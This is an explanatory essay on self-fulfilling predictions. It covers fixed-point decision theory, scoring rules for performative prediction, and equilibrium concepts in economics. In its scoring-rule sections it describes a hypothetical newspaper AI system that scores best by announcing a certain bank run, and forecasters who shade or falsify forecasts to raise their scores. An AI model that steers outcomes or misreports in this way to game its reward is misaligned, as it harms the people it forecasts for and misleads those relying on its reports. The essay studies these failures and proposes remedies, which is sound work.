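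Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know the whole of R, including how far the public believes the forecast, because each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative.

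Palacio-Vera also considers people he calls "trackers", who do whatever they expect others to do. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when no private forecast could have been, because publishing the forecast settles what people will do, which was not settled before.

### Beliefs that change their own odds

A private belief can also affect whether it comes true. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber imagines a mind reader who measures your credence x in a proposition and then sets the proposition's chance to f(x). If you know both f and your own credence, your credence has to be a fixed point of f. Otherwise you would be giving the proposition one probability while certain that its chance was another.

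Suppose the mind reader sets the chance to 0.9 if your credence is 1/2 or less, and to 0.1 if it is higher. No credence is then rational. Reaber calls this a theoretical dilemma. He examines several arguments that such dilemmas are impossible and thinks they all fail. He is more hopeful that real people can avoid them, because an actual mind reader could measure your credence only roughly. The chance you expect would then vary continuously with your credence, so there would be a fixed point, a credence equal to the chance you expect when you hold it.

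Inexact measurement doesn't remove every difficulty. In another of Reaber's cases, someone will ask you tomorrow whether your credence today in some event was more likely above 1/2 or not. She will set the event's chance to about 0.1 if you answer "above" and about 0.9 if you answer "not above", and you intend to answer truthfully. If you settle on a low credence, you can foresee that your answer will make the chance high, and if you settle on a high one, that it will make the chance low. The only option that might work is to stay near 1/2 today and move to 0.9 or 0.1 once you know your answer. Reaber worries that this may be a real dilemma for people not very different from us.

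When there are several fixed points, the agent has the opposite problem. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2013) describes a case called *Leap*, in which Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, trying to find the courage to jump. Confidence helps him. In her version his chance of success simply equals his confidence, so any level of confidence is accurate. For an illustration with fewer solutions, let x be his confidence and let his chance of success be

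f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

Setting f(x) = x gives x(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope of f is 6x − 6x². If Bob's confidence is a small distance d from a fixed point, his chance of success differs from that point by about d times the slope there. His chance of success is therefore closer to the fixed point than his confidence is if the slope is between −1 and 1, and further away if the slope is steeper.

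| Bob's confidence | His chance of success | Slope | Effect on nearby confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | attracts |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | repels |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | attracts |

If Bob begins with a confidence of 0.6 and keeps revising it to match his chance, it rises to 0.648, 0.716, and 0.803, and approaches 1. If he begins at 0.4, it falls to 0.352, 0.284, and 0.197, and approaches 0. It stays at 1/2 only if he starts exactly there.

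All three fixed points are accurate, so accuracy in this sense gives Bob no reason to prefer one. Reaber considers a stricter standard, on which an agent should maximise the expected accuracy of her credence. This favours the fixed points furthest from 1/2, because a credence of 1/2 is only moderately accurate whatever happens. The standard rules out Bob's middle fixed point but leaves a tie between certain success and certain death. Reaber finds it implausible that rationality requires extreme credences, and he doubts that theoretical rationality has any informative rule for choosing among fixed points.

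### Choosing the best fixed point

Bob does have a reason other than accuracy to prefer 1. *When wishful thinking works*, a forum post that credits its idea to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, proposes that an agent with several fixed points should believe the one with the highest expected utility. Its example is a patient whose illness responds to a placebo, provided she believes it will work. She may as well believe it, since she will then be right and get better.

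According to the post, she should restrict herself to fixed points even if an inaccurate belief would have better effects, because she can't choose a belief for its effects without relying on a forecast of those effects. If she adopts the probabilities p because f(p) would follow, then she is really acting on f(p), and p is no longer her belief in the relevant sense.

Garrabrant, Demski and several colleagues have developed this idea into *fixed-point decision theory* (FixDT). An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a probability distribution. An agent following FixDT starts with a function b from distributions to distributions, where b(p) is what it thinks would be true if it believed p. It must then settle on a distribution p that meets two constraints:

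- the epistemic constraint: b(p) = p;
- the instrumental constraint: among all the distributions that satisfy b(p) = p, p has the highest expected utility.

The epistemic constraint is the accuracy half of the consistency condition. The other half requires a policy that is best given the forecast, whereas under the instrumental constraint the agent chooses the forecast itself. An ordinary prior is the special case in which b returns the same distribution whatever the agent believes, so b has only one fixed point and the agent has nothing to choose. Demski suggests requiring b to be continuous to guarantee a fixed point, and defends this as a limit on how precisely an agent can know its own beliefs.

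These functions can be combined by weighted averages, as probability distributions can. With weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the mixture sends p to w₁b₁(p) + w₂b₂(p). Mixtures can also combine partial constraints. For example, b₁ might adjust any forecast just enough to give rain a probability of 1/5, while b₂ allows only cases in which a match is cancelled exactly when it rains. Neither function determines a complete forecast by itself, but their mixture has only one fixed point that gives positive probability to both a cancelled match in the rain and a match played in dry weather. For any positive weights, those probabilities are 1/5 and 4/5 respectively.

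FixDT can also treat actions as self-fulfilling beliefs. Suppose an engineer connects a robot's motor to the robot's forecast, so that the motor runs with whatever probability the robot assigns to its running. Every probability is then a fixed point. By picking the one with the highest expected utility, the robot does what an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would do. It needs no separate list of available actions, because its actions are the parts of the world that respond to its beliefs.

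Reaber gives a human example of this. A king holds you captive and has each prisoner executed with a probability equal to your credence that the prisoner will die. At first you might try to guess each prisoner's fate, but after many days you might come to think of yourself as deciding it as you read the file. The philosopher David Velleman has defended forming such beliefs without waiting for evidence, while his critics insist that a rational belief must rest on evidence. Reaber leans towards Velleman because he can't see what purpose the critics' rule would serve when the belief is certain to be accurate either way.

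### Learning which beliefs come true

An agent can use FixDT well only if it knows how the world responds to its beliefs. Demski doubts that it could learn this in general. After adopting a belief, the agent sees the outcome but not its probability, and it only adopts beliefs that are fixed points of the function it currently uses to model the world's response.

Bob's leap illustrates the difficulty. Suppose he gives weight 1 − w to the true function f and weight w to a false one, on which his chance of success is always half his confidence. Any fixed point of the mixture other than 0 must satisfy

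(1 − w)(3x − 2x²) + w/2 = 1.

The expression 3x − 2x² is never more than 9/8, so the equation has no solution when w is above 1/5. Bob's only fixed point is then 0. He is certain before each leap that he will fail, and he does. Both functions predict this failure, so however often he survives the fall and tries again, he never learns that he would have made it across if he had been confident.

Repelling fixed points are even harder to learn. Suppose Bob gives more weight to functions that pushed his forecast in the direction of what happened. At a confidence of 0.9, his chance of success is 0.972, so he succeeds more often than he expected, and functions that pushed him towards 1 gain weight. At 0.52, his chance is about 0.53, so functions that pulled him back towards 1/2 lose weight on average. His forecast therefore moves away from 1/2, even though 1/2 is a fixed point.

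That does Bob no harm, but a repelling fixed point can be the best one available. If an engineer connects the robot's motor so that certainty of "on" and certainty of "off" both repel while 50 per cent attracts, the robot can't easily learn to control the motor. The engineer could make the good fixed points attract by having the motor shift the robot's probabilities towards better outcomes before acting on them. Demski finds this unsatisfying because the motor would then be making part of the decision.

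In an online discussion, one participant argued that this is no worse than an ordinary agent's ignorance of actions it never tries. Even if some strange ritual would create utopia, a person who never tries it won't find out. He also argued that an agent could search for repelling fixed points. If its beliefs push outwards everywhere on the boundary of a region, there must be a fixed point inside, so the agent can guess where it is, try that point, and adjust its estimate based on what happens.

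Demski replied that an agent that explores without breaking the epistemic constraint can test only the fixed points it already believes in. He also compared the competing functions to traders who bet on outcomes, and claimed that a trader who held the forecast at a repelling point would make no reliable profit and would eventually go broke. The other participant answered that once the agent adopts a true fixed point, any function that predicts otherwise will be wrong there and lose money. Neither offered a proof. The other participant's argument seems right once the agent has adopted the new forecast, but it doesn't explain how an agent would come to adopt a forecast that its current beliefs rule out.

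Another participant thought it was acceptable to limit the theory to attracting fixed points. He described an agent that watches two devices, one that it controls and one that behaves like a fair coin, and argued that the agent would learn from the record which one it controls.

### Paying a forecaster who can affect the outcome

A forecaster who works for someone else may be choosing the forecast that pays best. A *scoring rule* gives her a score S(p, i) if she reports the distribution p and outcome i occurs. The rule is *strictly proper* if, whenever the outcome has some fixed distribution q, reporting q earns a strictly higher expected score than any other report. The quadratic rule is an example:

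S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + … + pₙ²).

This definition assumes that the report doesn't affect q. Machine learning researchers call a prediction *performative* when it does. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows in a model with two outcomes that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions. It also constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in that model.

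Let f(p) be the distribution of outcomes after the forecaster reports p, and call a report honest if p = f(p). *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a response f that has exactly one fixed point and for which some dishonest report scores higher than the honest one.

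Their proof starts with any distribution p* that gives every outcome some probability, and defines

f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*,

where α lies between 0 and 1. If α = 0, every report comes true. The expected score of an honest report under a strictly proper rule is a strictly convex function of the distribution, so it can't be highest at p*, and some other report p′ scores more. If α is slightly above 0, p* becomes the only fixed point. But scores change continuously with α, so for a small enough α the report p′ still earns more than p*, although it is now slightly false.

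With the quadratic rule, two outcomes, α = 0.1 and p* = 60 per cent, the honest report has an expected score of 0.52. If the forecaster reports 90 per cent, the true chance becomes 87 per cent and her expected score rises to 0.77. Her score rises because the outcome is easier to predict, which far outweighs the small penalty for the three-point error.

No scoring rule therefore rewards honesty in every case, as one of the authors observed in a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier forum post on this work. A rule that rewards honesty when the forecast has no effect is strictly proper by definition, and every strictly proper rule fails for some response to the forecast.

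These failures aren't rare. With two outcomes, an honest report can be a smooth maximum of the expected score only if, by coincidence, the response is flat at that report or the report is the one where honest reports score worst. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a response drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring report is almost surely not honest, setting aside reports that give some outcome zero probability.

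The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, if a one-point change in the report moves the true chance by at most L points, the best-scoring report is wrong by at most L/2. Suppose L is 0.2 and the honest report is 87.5 per cent. The forecaster scores best by reporting 100 per cent, which raises the true chance to 90 per cent and her expected score from 0.78 to 0.80. Her report is then wrong by ten points, or 0.1, which is the maximum under the bound. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations of 948 random linear responses with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the true distribution averaged 0.10.

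For two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the stakes then vary enormously with the true probability. Oesterheld and colleagues say that an employer might have to offer an expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the true probability is near 2/3, but a few cents when it is near 1/2. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error below a certain level, which grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small.

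### Predictable outcomes and good outcomes

A forecaster with several fixed points may choose the one that is easiest to predict, whether or not it is good for anyone. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the prediction. If the system reports a probability p, the true chance of a run is

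p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Applying the quadratic rule gives these expected scores:

| Reported chance of a run | True chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The honest reports of 10 and 90 per cent score equally well, although the depositors would much prefer the first. If the system may report any probability, it scores best by announcing that a run is certain, because the announcement makes a run very likely and the score does not count the harm to the bank.

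A forecast can also be nearly accurate and yet far from the only honest one. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case where the single fixed point is 80 per cent, but any lower report produces a true probability close to the report itself. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster who reports 0 makes the true probability 2.4 per cent and has an expected score of 0.95, compared with 0.68 for the honest report. Checking her forecasts against results would reveal an error of only 2.4 points. It would not show that her report had kept the probability 78 points lower than an honest report would have.

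One remedy is to stop the forecaster from taking her own influence into account. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers a system that picks the best report for a given distribution of outcomes, ignoring the report's effect on that distribution. A report is called *performatively stable* if it is the best report for the distribution it produces. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the honest ones.

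If such a system updates repeatedly, each new report equals the true chance that followed the last one. In the bank example, the reports approach 10 per cent from any start below 60 per cent and 90 per cent from any start above it. According to the post, this is safer than maximising the score, because the outcome depends on where the system starts and the system isn't steering towards it. But the depositors still suffer a run if the first report is 70 per cent. The newspaper can't easily fix this by lowering its forecasts, since readers who notice can adjust them back up.

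Forecasters can also influence a decision by predicting what each option would lead to. Suppose 50 per cent of patients recover with treatment A and 10 per cent with treatment B, and a doctor gives whichever treatment has the better forecast. Under the quadratic scoring rule, an accurate forecast has an expected score of 0.5 if the doctor chooses A and 0.82 if he chooses B. A forecaster can therefore raise her expected score by reporting 5 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. The doctor then gives B, her forecast for B is accurate, and nobody tests her false forecast for A.

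*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that decision makers can't in general rely on forecasts about each option to choose the best one. Later work showed that a forecaster will be accurate about every option if the decision maker gives each one some chance of being chosen. This isn't always practical, since a doctor, for example, can hardly commit to giving a bad treatment at random.

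*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game instead. Suppose two forecasters each receive their own score minus the other's, and the doctor follows the more hopeful forecast. If one reports 5 per cent for A and the other truthfully reports 50, the doctor gives A, and the honest forecaster scores about 0.4 higher than the other on average. Neither gains from making the outcome easier to predict, because that would help both equally.

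*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) instead uses the fact that a forecast may affect which treatment the patient gets but not her recovery once the treatment is settled. A forecast for each treatment then has a definite correct value, and no fixed-point problem arises. Ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail, as the doctor's case illustrates, and the paper proves a general impossibility result. To address this, it proposes either tying the forecaster's score to the decision maker's utility or basing the score on an unbiased estimate of how far the forecast was from the distribution it produced.

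The quadratic rule shows why the second method helps. The expected score equals the score of an honest report minus the squared distance between the report and the truth. The first term is higher when the outcome is more predictable, and a score based only on distance omits it. Every honest report then gets the maximum score, so the newspaper's system would no longer gain by predicting a run with certainty. It would also have no reason to prefer a 10 per cent chance of a run to a 90 per cent one, so someone else would have to make that choice.

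Both methods assume that the forecast affects the outcome only through known intermediate steps, and Boeken and colleagues admit that this may be hard to justify in practice. For example, a patient who hears that only one in ten recover may stop taking her medicine, so the forecast can affect her chance of recovery even if it doesn't change the treatment her doctor chooses.

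## Equilibrium in games as mutually correct prediction

A newspaper that knows how its readers react to a forecast can treat their reaction as a fixed function. In a game, the players forecast each other, so several forecasts have to come true together. A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others. It applies the consistency condition to all players at once, because each player correctly forecasts what the others will do and would choose her own policy given that forecast.

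John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has such an equilibrium if the players can randomise. His proof uses Kakutani's theorem, with the whole list of policies in place of a single agent's policy. The proof doesn't explain how players come to forecast each other correctly. (The usual guarantee for Bayesian learners assumes that their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some probability to what the others really do.)

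### Playing against a copy

Suppose an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent that always follows the same policy as the agent, as an exact copy would. Bell and colleagues point out that a policy π is then ratifiable exactly when (π, π) is a Nash equilibrium. Both conditions require every action that π uses to be a best response to an opponent who plays π.

In their coordination game, two players each choose a or b. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. If the agent and its copy choose a with probability p, then a is worth 2p and b is worth 1 − p. Action a is better when p is above 1/3 and b is better when p is below 1/3, so there are three consistent policies:

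| Probability of a | a is worth | b is worth | Policy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The policy's value is 2p² + (1 − p)² = 3p² − 2p + 1, which is lowest at p = 1/3. The consistent mixture is therefore the worst policy the agent could adopt. It is also fragile. If p rises slightly above 1/3, action a looks better and the agent has reason to raise p further.

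Always choosing b is also consistent, although it earns half as much as always choosing a. A UDT agent that knows it faces a copy would choose a, because it compares what each policy earns when both copies follow it. Two strangers can't assume they will choose alike, and if each correctly expects the other to choose b, neither gains by switching alone.

In a zero-sum game, consistency rules out bad policies more effectively. Bell and colleagues consider an opponent who sees the agent's policy and plays a best response to it. A policy is then ratifiable only if it gives the agent the highest payoff the agent can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, that policy is to choose each option a third of the time.

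### The policymaker and the public

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, studied a game between a policymaker and the public. The policymaker chooses inflation, and the public forms an expectation about it beforehand. Unemployment falls only if inflation turns out higher than expected, for instance because firms and workers have already fixed their prices and wages. Let x be inflation and e expected inflation, both in per cent, and suppose that unemployment is

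u = 5 − (x − e).

The 5 per cent is the *natural rate*, the level of unemployment when the public's forecast is correct. Kydland and Prescott do not specify how much society dislikes inflation and unemployment. For illustration, let the loss be u² + x².

If the public expects no inflation, the policymaker can treat e = 0 as fixed and minimise (5 − x)² + x². The best choice is x = 2.5, which lowers unemployment to 2.5 and the loss to 12.5. But once the public expects 2.5 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 and the loss rises to 31.25. The policymaker's best response is then to surprise the public again, with inflation of 3.75 per cent. For any expectation e, the best choice is x = (5 + e)/2, which equals e only when both are 5.

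| Public expects | Policymaker sets | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 31.25 |
| 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

The fourth row is the only outcome in which the public predicts inflation correctly and the policymaker does not want to change policy. Kydland and Prescott call such a policy "consistent" because it is the best choice at each date given the situation at that date. It leaves unemployment at 5, where it would have been anyway, and adds 5 per cent inflation. A binding commitment to zero inflation would halve the loss to 25, but the policymaker would be tempted to break it, because raising inflation to 2.5 per cent would then lower the loss to 12.5.

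If the public always forecasts correctly, unemployment is 5 whatever the policy, and the loss is 25 + x², so the best policy is x = 0. But some inflation always looks better than none to a policymaker who takes the forecast as given. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, since taking both boxes always looks better once the prediction has been made.

Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker in this position goes wrong even if he takes full account of how today's decision affects the future. This is because people acted earlier on what they expected him to do now, and by the time he decides, he has no reason to count that effect. They give the example of a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. If people do build there, the government will find it worthwhile to put up dams to protect them. People foresee this and build, although they would have stayed away if the government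 could have credibly refused to protect them. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented something, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but that isn't a sensible rule for encouraging inventions.

These arguments rely on people forecasting policy reasonably well. The calculation above uses *rational expectations*, the assumption that the public's forecast equals the true average of inflation given what the public knows. Individual forecasts can still be wrong, but the public could not have predicted the errors. Kydland and Prescott grant that economists were still debating whether real forecasts are rational, and they mention a study that found systematic errors in firms' forecasts. But they argue that their conclusion holds even if policy is only partly predictable.

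In the example, suppose the public always expects half of actual inflation, so that e = x/2. A policymaker who takes e as given then ends up at x = 3.33, with unemployment of 3.33 and a loss of about 22.2. The best rule is now x = 2, which leads to unemployment of 4 and a loss of 20. This rule includes some inflation because the public underestimates it, but choosing afresh each time still does worse.

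### Evidence gathered under another policy

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that studying past data may not help a policymaker avoid such mistakes. People's behaviour depends on the policy they expect, so relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. This argument became known as the *Lucas critique*. According to the background paper for the Nobel Prize (2004), it created a demand for a new way of analysing policy, which Kydland and Prescott's work helped to meet.

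*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) illustrates the problem with a peasant and a dictator. The peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him and nothing to the dictator, or plant it and grow 4 units. The dictator then takes either 1 unit or all 4. Suppose she has committed to taking everything only if there is a war, which happens half the time. Planting is then worth 1.5 to the peasant on average, so he plants, and the dictator collects 2.5 on average.

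After some years, an econometrician studies the records. Revenue was 4 in high-tax years and 1 in low-tax years, so he advises the dictator to set high taxes every year. When she does, the peasant eats his seed corn and her revenue drops to zero. The econometrician's estimates were correct, but they held only while the peasant expected low taxes half the time. The driverless-car experiment that Bell and colleagues describe misleads the car's designers for the same reason.

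Re-estimating the relationship after each change doesn't necessarily solve this. Kydland and Prescott simulated policymakers who estimate a model, choose the best policy for it, see people's behaviour change, and estimate again. In most of their examples the process settled on the consistent but inferior policy. In others it never settled, and attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

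### Moves that nobody makes

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' forecasts are correct even about moves that nobody makes, but no sensible player would choose some of these moves if given the chance. In a simplified game from Fudenberg and Levine's paper, a policymaker chooses high or low inflation, and a representative consumer sees the choice and then picks high or low unemployment. The policymaker gets 2 if unemployment is low, plus 1 if inflation is low. The consumer prefers low unemployment whatever the inflation rate.

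The sensible outcome is low inflation and low unemployment, which gives the policymaker a payoff of 3. In another Nash equilibrium, the consumer's policy is to respond to low inflation with high unemployment. The policymaker predicts this correctly and chooses high inflation, which gives him 2 instead of the 1 he would get from low inflation. The consumer's policy doesn't reduce her payoff, because inflation is never low. Fudenberg and Levine ask why she would respond this way if it were.

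Game theorists can exclude this equilibrium by requiring every player to choose well at every point in the game, including points that the equilibrium never reaches. When players can see everything that has happened so far, they can find these choices by working backwards from the end. Choosing well is harder when a player doesn't know which of several unexpected moves led to what she observes. She needs a belief about which move was made, and Bayes' rule doesn't supply one because it would divide by a probability of zero.

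David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a solution in *Sequential Equilibria* (1982). They consider policies that are close to the equilibrium policies but give every available action a positive probability, as if players sometimes acted by mistake. Every observation is then possible, so Bayes' rule gives a belief for each one. As the policies approach the equilibrium, these beliefs may approach a limit. Kreps and Wilson call beliefs consistent with the equilibrium policies if they are the limit for some such sequence of policies. In a *sequential equilibrium*, the beliefs are consistent in this sense, and each player's policy is best from every observation onwards, given her beliefs.

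For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin and hides it from both Ann and Ben. Ann's equilibrium policy is to stay out of a room, and Ben sees only whether she enters. If she does enter, Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what Ben believes about the coin. But suppose Ann enters by mistake with probability ε. Because she hasn't seen the coin, she is as likely to make this mistake when it shows heads as when it shows tails. Ben must therefore consider heads and tails equally likely, however small ε is.

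The requirement sometimes allows more than one belief. Suppose the room has two doors, and Ben can't see which one Ann used. If Ann mistakenly uses the left door with probability ε and the right door with probability 3ε, Ben gives the left door a probability of 1/4. If the probabilities are instead ε and ε², his probability for the left door approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. Every belief about the doors is supported by some pattern of mistakes, and the definition doesn't favour one pattern over another.

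Kreps and Wilson's condition is stricter than Demski's observation calibration, which allows an agent to believe anything after an observation with probability zero. But their condition still assumes that players know each other's policies. A player who has learned only from experience may have no evidence about how others would respond to an action she has never taken.

### Mistakes that experience doesn't correct

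*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's policy is a best response to her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct on-path but may be wrong off-path. The players can repeat the game forever without observing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

The game with the inflation-setting policymaker has such an equilibrium. Suppose the consumer would in fact choose low unemployment whatever the inflation rate, but the policymaker wrongly believes that low inflation would lead to high unemployment. He chooses high inflation, sees low unemployment, as he expected, and never finds out about the alternative. (Fudenberg and Levine give his payoff as 1, but the payoffs they list add up to 2, compared with the 3 he could have had.)

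An observer would see the same moves here as in the Nash equilibrium with the perverse consumer, but the self-confirming account is more believable because it only requires the policymaker to be mistaken about something he has never tried. Fudenberg and Levine explain that every self-confirming equilibrium in a two-player game produces the same observed moves as some Nash equilibrium, if each player holds a single set of beliefs and everyone knows the probabilities of any chance events. With more players, or when players have to learn those probabilities, self-confirming equilibria can produce outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. For example, this can happen when two players disagree about how a third would react to a move that neither has made.

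A single agent facing an unknown environment can get stuck in the same way. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, imagine a woman betting repeatedly on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that holds 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls. She doesn't know these numbers, and after each draw she learns only whether she has won. If she keeps betting on green, she wins about 39 per cent of the time. This is better than one in three, so she may conclude that green is the most common colour and never discover that black would win half the time. Even if she tries black early on, a few unlucky draws can stop her from ever betting on it again.

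### A monetary policy that confirms itself

Battigalli and colleagues apply this to the policymaker's problem. In their model, the monetary authority chooses planned inflation a, and actual inflation x is a plus a random shock. With the numbers used earlier, unemployment is 5 − (x − a) plus another random shock. The public foresees planned inflation, so only unplanned inflation reduces unemployment. Average unemployment is 5 whatever the plan, and the best plan is a = 0.

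The authority doesn't know this. In its records, unemployment is one point lower whenever inflation happens to be one point higher, and it takes this for a trade-off it can exploit. It believes that unemployment is c − x on average, with the constant c estimated from the data. To minimise the sum of the squares, it plans inflation of c/2. Its estimate matches average unemployment only if c − a = 5. Substituting a = c/2 gives c = 10 and a = 5.

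The authority is right about the slope and about unemployment averaging 5 when inflation averages 5. But it believes that zero inflation would lead to unemployment of 10 and a loss of 100, when the true loss would be 25. So it accepts a loss of 50 every year, leaving aside the shocks, which add the same amount under any policy. This is the discretionary outcome from Kydland and Prescott's problem, but with a different cause. Their policymaker understands the economy but can't commit to a policy, whereas this authority could choose zero inflation but doesn't know that doing so would reduce its loss.

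More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose that the authority considers every model of the form u = c + ka − x, where k measures how far planned inflation offsets its own effect on unemployment. In the true model, c = 5 and k = 1, while in the authority's model, c = 10 and k = 0. When planned inflation is always 5, the data reveal only that c + 5k = 10, and both models satisfy this equation. Less extreme beliefs can support policies in between:

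| Believed fall in unemployment per point of planned inflation | Planned inflation | Believed unemployment at zero inflation | Actual unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 5 | 31.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The authority in each row predicts its own results perfectly, but only the last one has the right model. An authority can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose planned inflation did reduce unemployment point for point from a base of 5. The best plan would then be inflation of 2.5, with a loss of 12.5. An authority convinced that no trade-off exists would plan for zero inflation, see unemployment of 5 as expected, and incur a loss of 25.

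Battigalli and colleagues prove that, for a single decision maker, a more informative self-confirming policy is at least as good as a less informative one. Suppose policies A and B are both self-confirming, and the data from A rule out every model that the data from B would rule out. Any model that fits A's data then gives the correct payoff for B as well. An agent that settles on A therefore knows B's payoff and still chooses A, so A is at least as good. If the agent's observations are equally informative whatever it does, every self-confirming policy is therefore optimal, so the woman at the urn would learn to bet on black if she could see each ball.

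### How long such mistakes last

Fudenberg and Levine contrast these mistakes with those that Lucas described. The dictator who taxes everything soon notices that her revenue has vanished, but a policymaker who wrongly rejects a good policy gets no such warning, so his mistake can last longer. In their simulations, policymakers choose between a familiar option worth 0 and an untried one that they wrongly expect to be worse. With a discount factor of 0.5, which means next period's payoff counts half as much as this period's, they never try it. With a discount factor of 0.9, mildly pessimistic policymakers usually learn the untried option's value if it is much better than they think, but sufficiently pessimistic ones still never try it.

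Small experiments are a more serious threat to some of these equilibria. If the authority that plans 5 per cent inflation tried 4 per cent for a while, its own model would predict unemployment of 6 per cent and a loss of 52, only 2 more than usual. Unemployment would actually average 5 per cent, and the loss would be 41. Even with the wrong model, the authority would expect to lose little by experimenting, and it would see the difference in a reasonable time if the shocks were small enough. Fudenberg and Levine similarly doubt that mistaken beliefs lead businesses to keep bad prices, since businesses change prices often and see the results.

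But a small experiment can also mislead. Fudenberg and Levine describe an international agency that has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses and investors move all their money to the other, so the agency concludes that abolishing monopolies drives investment away. If both countries abolished them together, investors would stay in both and total welfare per country would rise from 3 to 4. Experiments in one country at a time only reinforce the agency's mistaken belief. Battigalli and colleagues see no easy way to correct such mistakes in economic policy, because large experiments can be very costly and the results of small ones may not carry over to the whole economy.

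Laboratory games provide some evidence that people lose money because of beliefs they haven't tested. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Responders knowingly give up money when they reject low offers. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers lose three to five times as much as responders do by making offers that aren't the most profitable, a loss they could discover only by trying other offers. However, subjects typically play only about ten rounds, so these losses may partly reflect a lack of time to experiment.

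The historical evidence is less favourable to a purely self-confirming account. An authority in a self-confirming equilibrium has no reason to change its policy, yet inflation in the United States accelerated in the 1970s and fell sharply in the 1980s. Fudenberg and Levine cite work by Thomas Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha, who argue that a fixed misperception explains neither change. The three argue that much of what happened is explained by their own model, in which the authorities misunderstand the trade-off between inflation and unemployment but revise their beliefs as data accumulate.

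## Agents that predict their own actions

In a Nash equilibrium, the players forecast each other correctly. Players who start without correct forecasts have to learn them while the other players are learning about them. Suppose Ann and Ben are programs that can read each other's code. Ann could run Ben's program to predict his action, but his program would run hers, which would run his, and neither would finish. Ben's action depends on what he expects Ann to do, so to forecast him she must also forecast herself. She needs a *self-model*, the part of her beliefs that predicts her own actions.

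A self-model can easily contradict itself. If Ann's forecasting method is an ordinary program that always gives an answer, she can apply it to herself and then take whichever action it rates less likely. Opponents can exploit the same weakness. In *matching pennies*, Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins otherwise. If Ben can run the method Ann uses to forecast him, his best policy is to show whichever side it rates less likely.

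### The grain-of-truth problem

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a result in 1993 about repeated games in which each player has a prior over the others' policies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response. If every player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives some probability to what the others really do, the players' forecasts become accurate, and they eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching policies.

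But Ben's policy is a best response to his own prior, which must include Ann's best response to hers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens if someone tries to repair a prior that is too narrow. Adding Ben's policy to the ones Ann considers changes her beliefs, which may change her best response to one that Ben doesn't consider. Adding that policy to the ones Ben considers may then change his best response. The process can stop only at a set of policies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

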